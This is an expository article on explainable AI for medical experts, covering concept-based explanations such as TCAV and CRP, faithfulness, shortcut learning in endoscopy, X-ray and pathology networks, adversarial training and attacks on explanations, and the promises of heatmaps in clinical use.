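# Explainable AI for domain experts: robustness, interpretability and global concept explanations

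## What is a global concept explanation, and who is it for?

Explainable AI is research that tries to make the behaviour of trained machine-learning models understandable to people. Most of it concerns deep networks, which are used for nearly all current image recognition and whose internal workings consist of millions of unlabelled numbers. A global concept explanation states how a property that people can name, such as "polyp" or "striped", affects a network's predictions across a whole class of inputs. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced a widely used method for computing such explanations, intended to require little or no machine-learning expertise from its users.

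Suppose a hospital has a network that labels images from endoscopy, a camera examination of the digestive tract, as normal or abnormal. In *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection*, Storås, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) trained a network like this, explained it in several ways and asked five gastroenterologists what they thought of the results.

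### What a deep network computes

An image enters the classifier as a list of numbers, one for each pixel and colour. The network passes this list through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers by adjustable numbers called weights, sums the products, applies a simple rule such as replacing negative values with zero, and passes a new list to the next layer. The list a layer produces for an image is called that layer's activation. Each entry in the list belongs to one neuron. Image networks group neurons into channels, and the neurons in a channel apply the same weights at different positions across the image. The last layer produces one score for "normal" and one for "abnormal", and the classifier assigns the label with the higher score.

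During training, a program feeds labelled images into the network, measures the error in the output and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce that error, repeating this many thousands of times. Storås and colleagues started with a network already trained on everyday photographs and continued training it on 7,378 images whose only labels were "normal" and "abnormal". No label identified a polyp, so the weights came to respond to whatever separated the two groups of images, which need not be diseased tissue. A feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no valid connection to it is called a shortcut. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) describes a possible shortcut in HyperKvasir, the public collection that supplied most of those endoscopy images. In that collection, insertion tubes appear mostly in images without abnormal findings.

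The adjustments during training depend on the gradient, which measures how much an output changes when one of the values it depends on changes slightly. Suppose one entry of an activation rises by 0.01 and the score for "abnormal" rises from 2.300 to 2.304. The gradient of the score with respect to that entry is then about 0.4. A negative gradient would mean that the same small increase lowers the score. Training uses the gradient of the error with respect to the weights, whereas many explanation methods keep the weights fixed and compute the gradient of a score with respect to pixels or activations. In both cases the gradient holds only for small changes, so it is a poor guide to what would happen if the polyp were removed from the image.

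### One classifier, three explanations

One image from the invented hospital shows a polyp at the lower left and an insertion tube along the upper edge. The network labels the image abnormal.

A heatmap marks the parts of the image that most affected this prediction. Grad-CAM, the heatmap method Storås and colleagues used, combines the gradient with the activation of a late layer and lays the result over the image in colour. Here a red patch covers the polyp, so the endoscopist can confirm in a second or two that the influential region contains the lesion and not the tube. But the patch doesn't show which property of the region mattered. It could have been the polyp's shape, redness or surface texture, or perhaps a reflection of the lamp. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (Longo, Brcic and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a heatmap that marks the teeth of a 20-year-old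 as the reason for the label "young adult". A reader can't tell whether the model relied on their white colour or on the smile. A heatmap is also a local explanation, meaning that it explains a single prediction, so it gives no information about the next patient's image.

A concept explanation of the same prediction also names the properties that influenced it. A concept is a property that a person can recognise and name, and endoscopists already use many. *Interpretable polyp classification via end-to-end Concept Bottleneck Models with vision-language concept alignment* (Ji, Feng and colleagues, 2026) takes 62 from the classification systems that doctors use for polyps, including colours, shapes and patterns of blood vessels. Its network is a concept bottleneck model, which predicts named concepts first and derives the label from them. For the image at hand, a concept explanation might show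 that "polyp" added 0.7 to the score for "abnormal" and that "instrument" subtracted 0.2, with a separate heatmap for each. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) presents CRP, a method of this kind that treats individual channels as carriers of concepts. The endoscopist now knows that the tube lowered the score, but the effect could be specific to this image. There is also more to read, and several of the gastroenterologists in the Storås study thought the extra information could be a barrier in the clinic.

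A global explanation describes how the network behaves over a whole class or dataset. For the class "abnormal", the hospital could compute a TCAV score for each concept. This score is the share of abnormal images for which moving the activation slightly in the direction of the concept raises the network's score for "abnormal". Suppose the hospital has 1,000 abnormal images. A small move towards "polyp" raises the "abnormal" score in 940 of them, so the TCAV score is 0.94. A small move towards "instrument" raises it in only 120, which gives 0.12. A value near 0.5 would indicate no consistent effect. The low value for instruments should worry the endoscopist because it suggests that a tube makes the network less likely to classify an image as abnormal. The network might then miss a polyp next to a tube, and noticing this pattern from individual heatmaps would take a long time.

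The global explanation gains this breadth by leaving out detail. It doesn't identify the images in which the tube changes the prediction, and since a TCAV score counts only whether the class score goes up, it doesn't measure by how much. It also covers only the concepts that someone thought to test. Storås and colleagues obtained the maximum TCAV score of 1 for "polyp" in the class "abnormal", but every abnormal image they used for the calculation contained a polyp. Their training label also covered oesophagitis, ulcerative colitis and haemorrhoids, and the score doesn't show how the network recognises those. *ConceptExplainer* (Huang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that shows explanations of single images alongside those of classes and the whole network, on the grounds that a summary alone can mislead readers.

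Heatmaps dominated the field when Kim and colleagues published their method in 2017. Researchers turned to concepts because people don't reason in pixels, and because anyone who wants a conclusion about a class has to inspect heatmaps one picture at a time. Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed the papers that followed, up to July 2023, and sorted them into nine categories. In early methods, people supplied the concepts; later methods also extracted candidates from the network itself. Achtibat and colleagues tied such concepts to individual predictions. Heatmaps are still the dominant form of explanation in gastrointestinal imaging, according to *A hybrid ViT-L/32–MaxViT-L architecture with adaptive gated fusion* (2026).

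### Interpretability and faithfulness

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability as the ability to explain or present a system in terms a person can understand, so it depends on who that person is. An explanation based on vessel patterns may be clear to an endoscopist but useless to someone without medical training. Other papers use the word differently. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) reserves "interpretability" for an understanding of a model's structure and mechanism, and uses "explainability" for the model's scientific content. Garouani, Mothe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, also distinguish the two terms, but somewhat differently. Doshi-Velez and Kim's broader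 definition suits domain experts better, since few endoscopists want to follow the arithmetic of a layer with 2,048 channels.

An explanation can be easy to understand but wrong. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the network computes. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) contrasts it with plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. The paper gives the example of a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a reason. If the reason sounds right but played no part in the calculation, the judge may be worse off than with no reason.

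The real endoscopy network had a milder problem. TCAV found only the polyp concept significant and instruments insignificant, as the gastroenterologists expected, but CRP linked instruments to the label "normal". To test this link, Storås and colleagues cut insertion tubes out of some images and pasted them into others. Accuracy on abnormal images fell from 0.943 to 0.783, while accuracy on normal images rose slightly. A pasted tube may also hide part of a lesion, so the drop could overstate the tube's effect. Still, TCAV's plausible explanation very likely missed that the network used instruments as a shortcut to the label "normal".

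Such experiments are indirect because nobody has a record of a network's "true" reasons to compare an explanation with. Researchers instead use stand-ins, such as changing the input and watching the output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on language models, notes that these stand-ins rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions, and it calls measuring faithfulness an open problem.

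### Three properties called robustness

"Robust" is even more ambiguous. Balendran, Beji and colleagues (2025), in *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare*, reviewed 274 publications and found eight meanings, from tolerance of missing data to resistance to deliberate attack. Two properties of the network and one property of its explanations matter most to an expert who has to rely on both.

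The most practical test is performance on data from a new source, such as another hospital, another brand of endoscope or a different mix of patients. The network of Storås and colleagues reached an accuracy of 0.953 on held-out test images and 0.880 on a set that included images from other collections. The second set had only 100 images, so its accuracy is uncertain by roughly six percentage points either way, and the direction of the change is more credible than its exact size.

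An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose to cause an error, usually too slightly for a person to notice. An attacker can use the gradient to compute how each pixel affects the network's score for "abnormal", then shift every pixel a tiny amount in the direction that lowers the score. The endoscopist sees the same polyp, but the network now labels the image normal. Such an attack has little in common with a change of endoscope, and a good result on a test of one doesn't guarantee a good result on a test of the other. *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications* accordingly lists natural and adversarial robustness as separate properties. Among the applications that Balendran and colleagues catalogued, 15% of those using deep learning addressed adversarial attacks, and none of the others did.

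Explanation stability is how little an explanation changes when the input, the example images that define a concept or the random starting point of the calculation changes slightly. Suppose the hospital brightens its polyp image slightly. The label stays "abnormal", so the prediction is robust to the change, but the explanation is unstable because the red patch moves from the polyp to the tube. Poeta and colleagues cite work in which simple modifications of the data misled heatmap-type methods in this way without affecting the network's output. Stability alone doesn't make an explanation trustworthy. The same survey cites gradient-based explanations that can stay the same after researchers replace the network's weights with random ones, which means they can hardly be faithful to the network.

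### Domain experts and what they do with a network

A domain expert is someone who knows the subject a network is applied to, such as a pathologist, a cell biologist or the endoscopist in the example, but who need not know machine learning. The five gastroenterologists in the Storås study were highly experienced endoscopists who also knew some machine learning, so their reactions may be more favourable, or at least better informed, than those of endoscopists in an average clinic. Experts can use explanations in at least four ways.

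A local explanation suits a doctor who must judge a single prediction, for example when a network labels a polyp benign during an endoscopy and the doctor has only moments to accept or overrule it. In *The Association Between Heatmap Position and the Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence*, Thijssen, Dehghani and colleagues (2025) ran four polyp classifiers on 2,133 images and compared their heatmaps with the true outlines of the polyps. For each extra percentage point of the heatmap that lay on the polyp, the odds of a correct diagnosis were between 1.3% and 3.9% higher. The researchers suggest that a doctor who sees the heatmap fall outside the polyp could reposition the endoscope and take a new image, but they did not test whether this improves the diagnosis.

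Experts can also audit a network before anyone uses it on patients. They check whether the network relies on sound evidence in general, and may have hours or days to do so. Software can flag unusual behaviour, but Pahde and colleagues observe that such behaviour may be a valid response to a rare condition. Distinguishing a valid response from a shortcut requires medical knowledge.

If the audit reveals a shortcut, experts can help to correct the network. An endoscopist who decides that "instrument" should not affect the diagnosis can mark images that contain tubes, and developers can use those marks to reduce the network's dependence on the tubes.

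The fourth use is learning from the network. A trainee might learn an established diagnostic sign from a network that applies it well. Thijssen and colleagues expect this benefit for less experienced endoscopists. A researcher might hope to discover a sign that is not yet in any textbook. But a concept that drives a network's predictions is at best a hypothesis about the disease, since the network may have found a shortcut.

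Doshi-Velez and Kim hypothesized that local explanations serve people who need a justification for one decision, while global explanations serve those looking for bias or scientific understanding. If they are right, global concept explanations are mainly useful for auditing and correcting models and for seeking new knowledge. The views of the five gastroenterologists give this some support, though the sample is small. One valued TCAV scores as a check on whether the network attends to the right patterns. Another wanted no explanations during a procedure and thought scientists would benefit more from them than clinicians would.

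## Why do experts need networks that are both robust and interpretable?

An expert who audits a network is largely looking for shortcuts, which are hard to find because they usually raise the network's measured accuracy. Researchers also call these Clever Hans effects, after a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that appeared to solve arithmetic problems. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* recounts how the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse was reacting to small changes in its handler's posture and expression.

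### How a shortcut arises

Suppose hospital A collects 1,000 images, 500 from healthy patients and 500 from patients with a disease. Technicians happen to place a small marker in the corner of 450 of the healthy images and 50 of the diseased ones. A rule that labels an image healthy if it has the marker, and diseased otherwise, is right for 450 healthy and 450 diseased patients, so it is 90% accurate. A true sign of the disease is visible in 400 of the diseased images and 100 of the healthy ones. A rule that uses only this sign is 80% accurate.

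Training favours the marker because it only reduces the average error on the training images. Even a network that had learned both cues would do no better on hospital A's images than the marker rule. If the two cues are independent within each group, 90 healthy images (500 × 0.9 × 0.2) and 40 diseased ones (500 × 0.1 × 0.8) contain both the marker and the true sign, so "healthy" is the better guess for these images. When both cues are absent, the counts are reversed and "diseased" is the better guess. The most accurate network for hospital A therefore follows the marker whenever the cues disagree, and gives every image the same label as the marker rule.

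At hospital B, technicians place the marker in half of the healthy images and half of the diseased ones. The marker rule therefore correctly classifies 250 of the 500 patients in each group, an accuracy of 50%, which is no better than chance. A rule based on the true sign would still be 80% accurate.

A test set from hospital A can't reveal the problem. Developers normally measure accuracy on images kept out of training, but the marker appears in those images at the same rates, so the network again scores about 90%. Held-out images expose overfitting, in which a network has memorised its training images, but the marker rule describes a real pattern in hospital A's images.

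The same thing happens in biology. *Current cancer driver variant predictors learn to recognize driver genes* examines programs that predict which mutations drive cancer, and shows that they had learned to recognise the genes in which such mutations tend to occur rather than the effects of the mutations themselves. Biologists often keep similar sequences out of the test set to avoid inflated results, but the paper points out that this precaution does not address the problem.

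### Pneumonia X-rays from three hospital systems

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) studied a real version of the two-hospital example. The researchers gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, but only 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. They trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, then tested all three on images not used in training.

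They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a network scores a randomly chosen image with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Training images | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both pooled | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
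| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both sources reached an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test set, but only 0.733 on the NIH images and 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images when the researchers tested them separately. The pooled score is higher because in nearly three out of four pairs of a sick and a healthy patient, the sick one comes from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from NIH. A network can rank such a pair correctly just by recognising the hospital. A rule that ignored the image and ranked patients only by hospital reached 0.861.

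Pooling did no visible harm in Indiana, where the pooled network's score of 0.815 was the highest of the three, but a reader who had seen only the 0.931 would have expected a much higher one. The Indiana figures are imprecise because that collection contained only 39 images with pneumonia. The two networks trained on a single source did about as well there as on images from their own source. In three of the study's five comparisons, performance clearly dropped at a new site.

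A separate network correctly identified the source of 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images. To test whether pneumonia networks use the hospital to predict disease, Zech and colleagues assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each source, each with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When the rate was 5% at both hospitals, the trained network had an AUC of 0.739 on images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 at those hospitals but fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The groups differed by design only in how strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, so this experiment is better evidence of a shortcut than the drop in performance between sites.

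A radiologist could have used heatmaps to see which parts of an image these networks relied on, which AUC does not measure. Heatmaps of the hospital-recognising network highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the left or right side of the body, and any radiologist knows that this token has no bearing on pneumonia. However, the token was only one of many cues. On average, about 36 of an image's 49 regions were each enough to identify an NIH image with at least 95% certainty, possibly because the hospitals process or compress their images differently. A pneumonia network could use such differences inside the lungs, and its heatmap would then look medically sensible.

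At Mount Sinai, pneumonia was more common on the wards than in the emergency department (41.1% against 32.8%), and a network could tell images from the two departments apart with 100% accuracy, so the department could serve as a cue for pneumonia. The departments used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with inverted colours, so that air appeared white. The researchers noticed this only after looking through the images by hand.

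### Shortcuts that many classifiers inherit

Zech's group trained each network for one set of diagnoses. Many newer systems start from a foundation model, a large network that its developers train once on a very large dataset, usually without task-specific labels. Other developers pass their own images through this model and train a small classifier on the activations. If the activations emphasise a shortcut, every classifier that uses them can inherit it.

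In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) simulated the early months of the COVID-19 pandemic, when X-rays of infected patients were scarce. They combined 2,597 older NIH X-rays of patients without the disease with 535 images from a public collection, 342 of which showed COVID-19. They passed these images through PubMedCLIP, a foundation model trained to match medical images with their captions, and trained a classifier on the activations. Its accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6%. It classified every NIH test image correctly but misclassified 10 of the 25 disease-free test images from the public collection as COVID-19. With so few images, this 40% error rate is a rough estimate.

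To find the cause, the researchers examined which parts of two images made PubMedCLIP treat them as similar. A foundation model places similar images close together, and the product of two images' activations measures how close they are. The team's method, BiLRP, traces this product back through the layers and divides it among pairs of regions, one from each image. For the pairs of COVID-19 images shown in the paper, the similarity came from text-like annotations on both X-rays. A radiologist would see at once that these annotations are not signs of infection.

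Measuring accuracy separately for each source would also have exposed the weakness, but only if someone knew where each image came from and thought to separate them. Kauffmann and colleagues found the reliance on text without needing that information or a particular diagnosis, so a developer could run the same check on a foundation model before anyone builds a classifier on it.

The effect also occurs in everyday photographs. CLIP, the general model from which PubMedCLIP derives, relied partly on a logo in the corner of two pictures of garbage trucks. When the researchers inserted a logo into every truck image, the accuracy of a classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5%, while that of a comparable network trained with labels fell only from 83.8% to 83.2%. In pictures of people with fish, two other models, SimCLR and BarlowTwins, responded to the person and hardly to the fish. The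 researchers attribute this more to the training procedure than to the data. Training presents these models with two different crops of the same photograph and teaches them to give both similar activations. A person in the centre tends to appear in both crops, so recognising the person is enough to match them.

*The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) reported Clever Hans effects in every model it tested for spotting unusual images, so the later paper's claim to be the first to show them in learning without labels is too strong. The later paper mainly adds the evidence on foundation models.

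Pathologists have particular reason to care about that evidence. *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?* (2024) cites earlier work in which the tissue staining, the scanner and the hospital each left traces in the images that caused errors in networks trained with labels. Developers hoped that foundation models would be unaffected because they learn from far more varied slides. Kömen, de Jong and colleagues tested 20 such models in *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (2026) and found robustness deficits in all of them, although some were much more robust than others. The less robust ones could cause serious errors in diagnoses based on them. Choosing a more robust model or correcting a model's activations afterwards reduced the risk but did not remove it. A pathologist can see that slides from two laboratories differ in colour, but needs an explanation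 of the network, or a direct test of it, to know whether its diagnosis depends on that difference.

### Why a test at a second hospital is not enough

A test at hospital B would have exposed the marker rule's failure, but experts also need explanations, because a drop in accuracy doesn't identify its cause. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) tested a COVID-19 network on two sets of X-rays from the same institution, collected over overlapping periods. Its AUC was 0.76 on the first set and 0.67 on the second. The difference might come from a shortcut or from a change in the patients, the virus or the equipment, and developers would respond differently to each.

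Some shortcuts also work at every hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, and many X-rays labelled with this condition already show the tube. A network could learn to detect the tube, which is easier to see than the collapsed lung. Since hospitals everywhere use such tubes, the network might pass repeated external tests. In an emergency department, it could then miss the patients who still need treatment. Zech and colleagues raise this possibility without testing it, but it shows why stable accuracy across sites is not enough. A doctor who learned that "chest tube" drives the prediction would recognise the fault immediately.

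A similar concern applies to networks that predict a tumour's molecular features, such as gene mutations, from ordinary stained slides. According to Oncology News' *Are AI pathology tools seeing real biology — or hidden bias?*, an analysis in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* suggests that these networks may rely on other tumour characteristics that tend to accompany the mutation. If the two occur together in most hospitals, the networks will be right most of the time. They will fail for patients who have one without the other, for whom a molecular test would have been most informative. In the University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk shortcut learning*, the pathology researcher Nasir Rajpoot argues that headline accuracies do not account for such effects.

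An explanation is also insufficient without evidence of robustness, as an industrial example from Kauffmann's paper shows. A simple inspection program compared each photographed product with pictures of flawless ones and reported a defect if the difference was large. Heatmaps placed most of the evidence on the actual defects and some on the background, and an engineer might reasonably have approved them. The researchers then replaced the software that shrinks the photographs with a better method that smooths the transitions between pixels, and the share of defective products that the program missed rose from 4% to 26%. The cause, which an ordinary heatmap could not have shown, was the program's reliance on very fine detail that smoothing removes. The researchers identified it with a more elaborate explanation that separated coarse patterns from fine ones.

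### Does training for robustness make a network easier to understand?

If making networks robust to disturbances also made them interpretable, developers could achieve both goals by pursuing one. The best-known argument for this link concerns adversarial training, in which developers train the network on altered inputs. Few doctors expect an attacker to tamper with their X-rays, but Cresswell (2025) notes in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* that researchers commonly use attacks to test robustness because they want stable performance even in unforeseen situations.

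Ordinary training minimises the average error on the images as they are. Adversarial training minimises the average error on the worst version of each image within a small distance of the original:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here x is an image, y its label, f the network with weights θ, L the error and δ the change to the image. The limit ε keeps the change too small for a person to notice. In each training step, the program first keeps the weights fixed and searches for the change that increases the error most. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the changed image.

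A simplified network that only multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds the results can show how adversarial training affects explanations. Suppose two such networks both give an image a score of 2, where a positive score means "abnormal". The first uses 50,000 pixels across the image, with a weight of 0.01 each. The second uses 500 pixels along the edge of a polyp, with a weight of 0.1 each. An attacker who may change each pixel by 0.005 can lower the first score by 50,000 × 0.01 × 0.005, or 2.5, which flips the label, but can lower the second by only 0.25. Adversarial training therefore favours the second network. The gradient of each score with respect to the pixels is the list of weights. A picture of the gradient shows faint speckle across the whole image for the first network and an outline of the polyp for the second.

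The argument also has a geometric version. For this kind of network, with a score of zero as the dividing line, the smallest change that flips the label has length |w·x| / ‖w‖, where w is the list of weights. This equals the length of the image x, treated as a list of numbers, multiplied by the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between x and w. For a given image, a network that is harder to fool therefore has a gradient that lines up more closely with the image and so looks more like it. Deep networks are more complicated, so the formula is only a guide for them.

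Citing Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), among others, Cresswell says that adversarial training fundamentally changes what a network represents, and reports that people often find the resulting features more interpretable for photographs. A readable gradient would help a doctor who uses heatmaps.

But adversarial training would not remove hospital A's marker rule, because the marker is large and distinct, and no change too small to notice can erase it. The rule would stay 90% accurate under attack, and the gradient would show the marker clearly. A doctor could then spot the shortcut more easily, but the network would still fail at hospital B.

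The benefit also seems to depend on the type of data. Cresswell argues that in data other than images, the features that survive an attack do not match the patterns people perceive in the way they do in images, and that adversarial training can then make explanations less faithful. For the mismatch, he cites studies of attacks on reading-comprehension and speech-recognition systems, which support a claim about training only indirectly. He also set out to collect harmful interactions and says that helpful ones exist, so his review shows that readability is not guaranteed, but not how often it fails. His doubt is still reasonable, because a person can judge whether two photographs look alike, but a biologist has no comparable sense of which small changes to 20,000 gene-activity values are imperceptible.

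Cresswell reports that robust training also lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs and increases the differences in accuracy between classes. A hospital might accept a small average drop in accuracy, but not if the model mainly gets worse at recognizing a rare disease.

### When the explanation changes and the prediction does not

Interpretability does not reliably make a network robust either. Citing *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile* by Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2019), Cresswell reports that an attacker can exploit the instability of explanations.

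An explanation can change while the prediction stays the same because the prediction depends on the value of a score, whereas many explanations depend on its slope. Suppose a score depends on a single input z and equals 2.3 + 0.001 × sin(1000z). The score always stays between 2.299 and 2.301, so the label never changes. But its slope is cos(1000z), which varies between +1 and −1. If z increases from 0 to about 0.003, the explanation changes from "a higher z strongly raises the score" to "a higher z strongly lowers the score". A deep network has many thousands of inputs, and an attacker can look for a combination of small changes that alters the heatmap but not the prediction.

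Cresswell adds that users tend to expect a single explanation for each prediction, and that one unstable explanation may lead them to doubt all the others. Attacks can also deceive an auditor. He cites work in which explanations concealed a model's use of sensitive personal attributes, and other work in which LIME, a popular explanation method, produced explanations that did not reflect the model's behaviour. LIME alters an input many times and fits a simple model to the resulting changes in output.

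### Attacks on concepts

A concept bottleneck model computes its label from the concepts, so its explanation is part of the prediction. In *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022) tested whether such models avoid this weakness. Their attacks look for small changes to an image that alter the predicted concepts as much as possible while the label stays the same. Some attacks erase a concept that the model had recognised, some introduce a concept that is absent, and some do both.

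Such attacks can succeed because many combinations of concepts lead to the same label. Suppose a model grades knee arthritis by adding half its value for "bone spurs" to half its value for "narrowed joint". An attack that raises the first value by 2 and lowers the second by 2 leaves the grade unchanged. The doctor receives a correct grade with false reasons. Sinha and colleagues warn that a false report of severe bone spurs could lead to expensive drugs or even surgery for a problem the patient doesn't have.

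The researchers attacked models for handwritten digits, birds and knee X-rays, using 500 random test images from each dataset and skipping those that a model had got wrong. The knee model predicted ten clinical concepts and a severity grade. When its two parts had been trained together, the erasing attack succeeded for 62% of the concepts, meaning that it moved their values by more than 2. A conventional attack, which does not take the concepts into account, succeeded for 0%. A test that checks only whether the label changes would therefore miss this weakness.

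Developers can also train the concept part first and then keep it fixed while they train the part that predicts the label. This lowered the erasing attack's success rate on all three datasets, to 54% for the knee X-rays. The researchers attribute the drop to avoiding the spurious links between concepts and label that form when both parts are trained together. But their results for the combined attack don't fully fit this explanation, because on the knee X-rays it moved the concept values by an average of 1.06 in the model trained in sequence and 0.57 in the model trained jointly.

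As a defence, Sinha and colleagues applied adversarial training to the concepts. They searched for the small change that most disturbs the concept predictions, then trained the model to predict the correct concepts despite it. They trained only the concept part for the first half of training and the whole model for the second half. With this schedule alone, the erasing attack succeeded on 54% of knee concepts, 59% of bird concepts and 51% of digit concepts. Adding the defence reduced these figures to 1%, 23% and 18%. The training used much the same kind of small change as the tests, so the results are weak evidence of how well the defence would work with a new scanner or a different group of patients.

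Explanations of already trained networks have the same weakness. Sinha and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Brown and Kvinge in which small changes to input images misled TCAV and similar methods. A TCAV result can also shift without an attack when someone chooses different example images for the concept.

### Concepts as a test of reliability

Concepts can nevertheless help to detect unreliable predictions. In *Unifying Model Explainability and Robustness via Machine-Checkable Concepts*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2020) added a second output to trained image classifiers that predicts properties some classes share and others lack, such as whatever cats and dogs have in common that zebras don't. If the network labels an image "cat" but the second output finds too few of the properties of cats, a program flags the prediction as unreliable.

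On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, 91% of the predictions passed this check. Of those, 93% were correct, compared with 48% of the predictions that failed. People also found the failed images harder, naming the right class 83% of the time, compared with 91% for the others. The check caught at least 98% of the altered images from three kinds of attack on the same collection, but only 41% from a fourth. With 100 classes, it caught about half. On a collection of clothing images, it also rejected 30% of the unaltered pictures, although 77% of those predictions were correct.

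An attacker who knows about the check can try to fool both outputs together. Nanda and colleagues found that this required changes about 17 times as large on CIFAR-10, and the changes are clearly visible in the examples they show. However, the program defines the properties automatically, and the researchers acknowledge that people may not be able to recognise or name them. A property that cats and dogs share could be paws, the absence of stripes or some mixture of both. Checking that the two outputs were consistent made the network's predictions more reliable without needing properties that people can name, but domain experts learned little about the reasons behind those predictions.

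Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, propose a similar check with concepts that people do understand. Their example is the rule that anything red and octagonal is a stop sign. They suggest searching for small changes to an image that make the network violate such a rule, including changes after which it still outputs "stop sign" but no longer recognises an octagon. Developers could then train the network on the violations. In endoscopy, a doctor might supply the rule that a polyp makes an image abnormal, whether or not a tube is visible. Dankworth and Schwalbe expect this training to improve both robustness and logical consistency, but they leave that hypothesis for future experiments.

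## What do explanation methods promise experts, and what have heatmaps delivered?

An explanation helps doctors only if it improves their decisions, which measurements on the network alone cannot show. Researchers therefore have to give explanations to doctors and record what the doctors do with them. Researchers have tested heatmaps this way far more often than any other kind of explanation.

### Five promises that experiments can test

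Explanations are supposed to help experts judge individual predictions, find the shortcuts a network relies on, correct the network and learn from it. In *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, Borra, Dey and colleagues (2026) also want doctors to be able to justify or contest a recommendation. These are all claims about what people will do, so experiments can test them.

| Promise | Result that would confirm it |
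|---|---|
| Experts accept right predictions and reject wrong ones | With the explanation, experts accept more of the right predictions and fewer of the wrong ones |
| Experts detect shortcuts | Experts examine several networks, some with a planted shortcut, and name the shortcut more often without raising more false alarms |
| Experts correct the network | After the correction, accuracy rises on images in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label |
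| Experts learn from the network | Experts diagnose new cases better without the network's help, or independent data confirm a sign they found through it |
| Experts can account for their decisions | A colleague who reads the recorded reasons can tell sound decisions from unsound ones, and the reasons match what the network computed |

To measure what an explanation adds, researchers also need to compare doctors who see a prediction and an explanation with doctors who see only the prediction. If the comparison group works without AI, any benefit could come from the prediction alone.

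Average accuracy is also a poor test of whether doctors accept the right predictions and reject the wrong ones. Suppose a network answers a yes-or-no question and is right in a share p of cases. A doctor accepts a share a of its right answers and a share b of its wrong ones. Rejecting a wrong yes-or-no answer leaves the right one, so the doctor's accuracy is

$$p\,a + (1-p)(1-b)$$

Suppose a network diagnoses 80 of 100 patients correctly. A doctor who accepts 85% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones diagnoses 80 patients correctly, 68 by accepting right answers and 12 by rejecting wrong ones. Developers then add a persuasive heatmap, and the doctor accepts 95% of the right answers and 70% of the wrong ones. The doctor now diagnoses 82 patients correctly (76 + 6), but accepts 14 of the 20 wrong answers, up from 8.

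At another hospital, the same network is right about only 60 patients in 100. If the doctor's acceptance rates stay the same, the doctor diagnoses 69 patients correctly with the heatmap and 75 without it. The heatmap made the doctor more trusting but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and more trust helps only while the network performs well. An explanation that worked as promised would raise a and lower b. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong, shows up as a high b.

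Some researchers have begun to measure this directly. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) gave clinicians a network that estimates gestational age from images, with learned examples to explain its estimates, and devised a new measure of appropriate reliance. They also emphasise how much clinicians differ in trust, reliance and performance, which an average would hide.

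An explanation can fulfil one of the five promises but not another. If a radiologist learns from heatmaps that a network relies on the metal token in the corner of the image, the radiologist has detected a shortcut, even if the heatmaps never change a diagnosis. A trial in which heatmaps improve diagnoses does not show whether anyone could use them to repair the network.

### What clinicians ask for

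The promises come mostly from developers and researchers. For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units to find out what clinicians themselves want. They showed the clinicians a prototype program that warns up to eight hours in advance that a patient is likely to deteriorate. For each of two patients, the prototype gave two explanations of the same warning, produced by different methods. Each listed the three factors that had contributed most to the warning.

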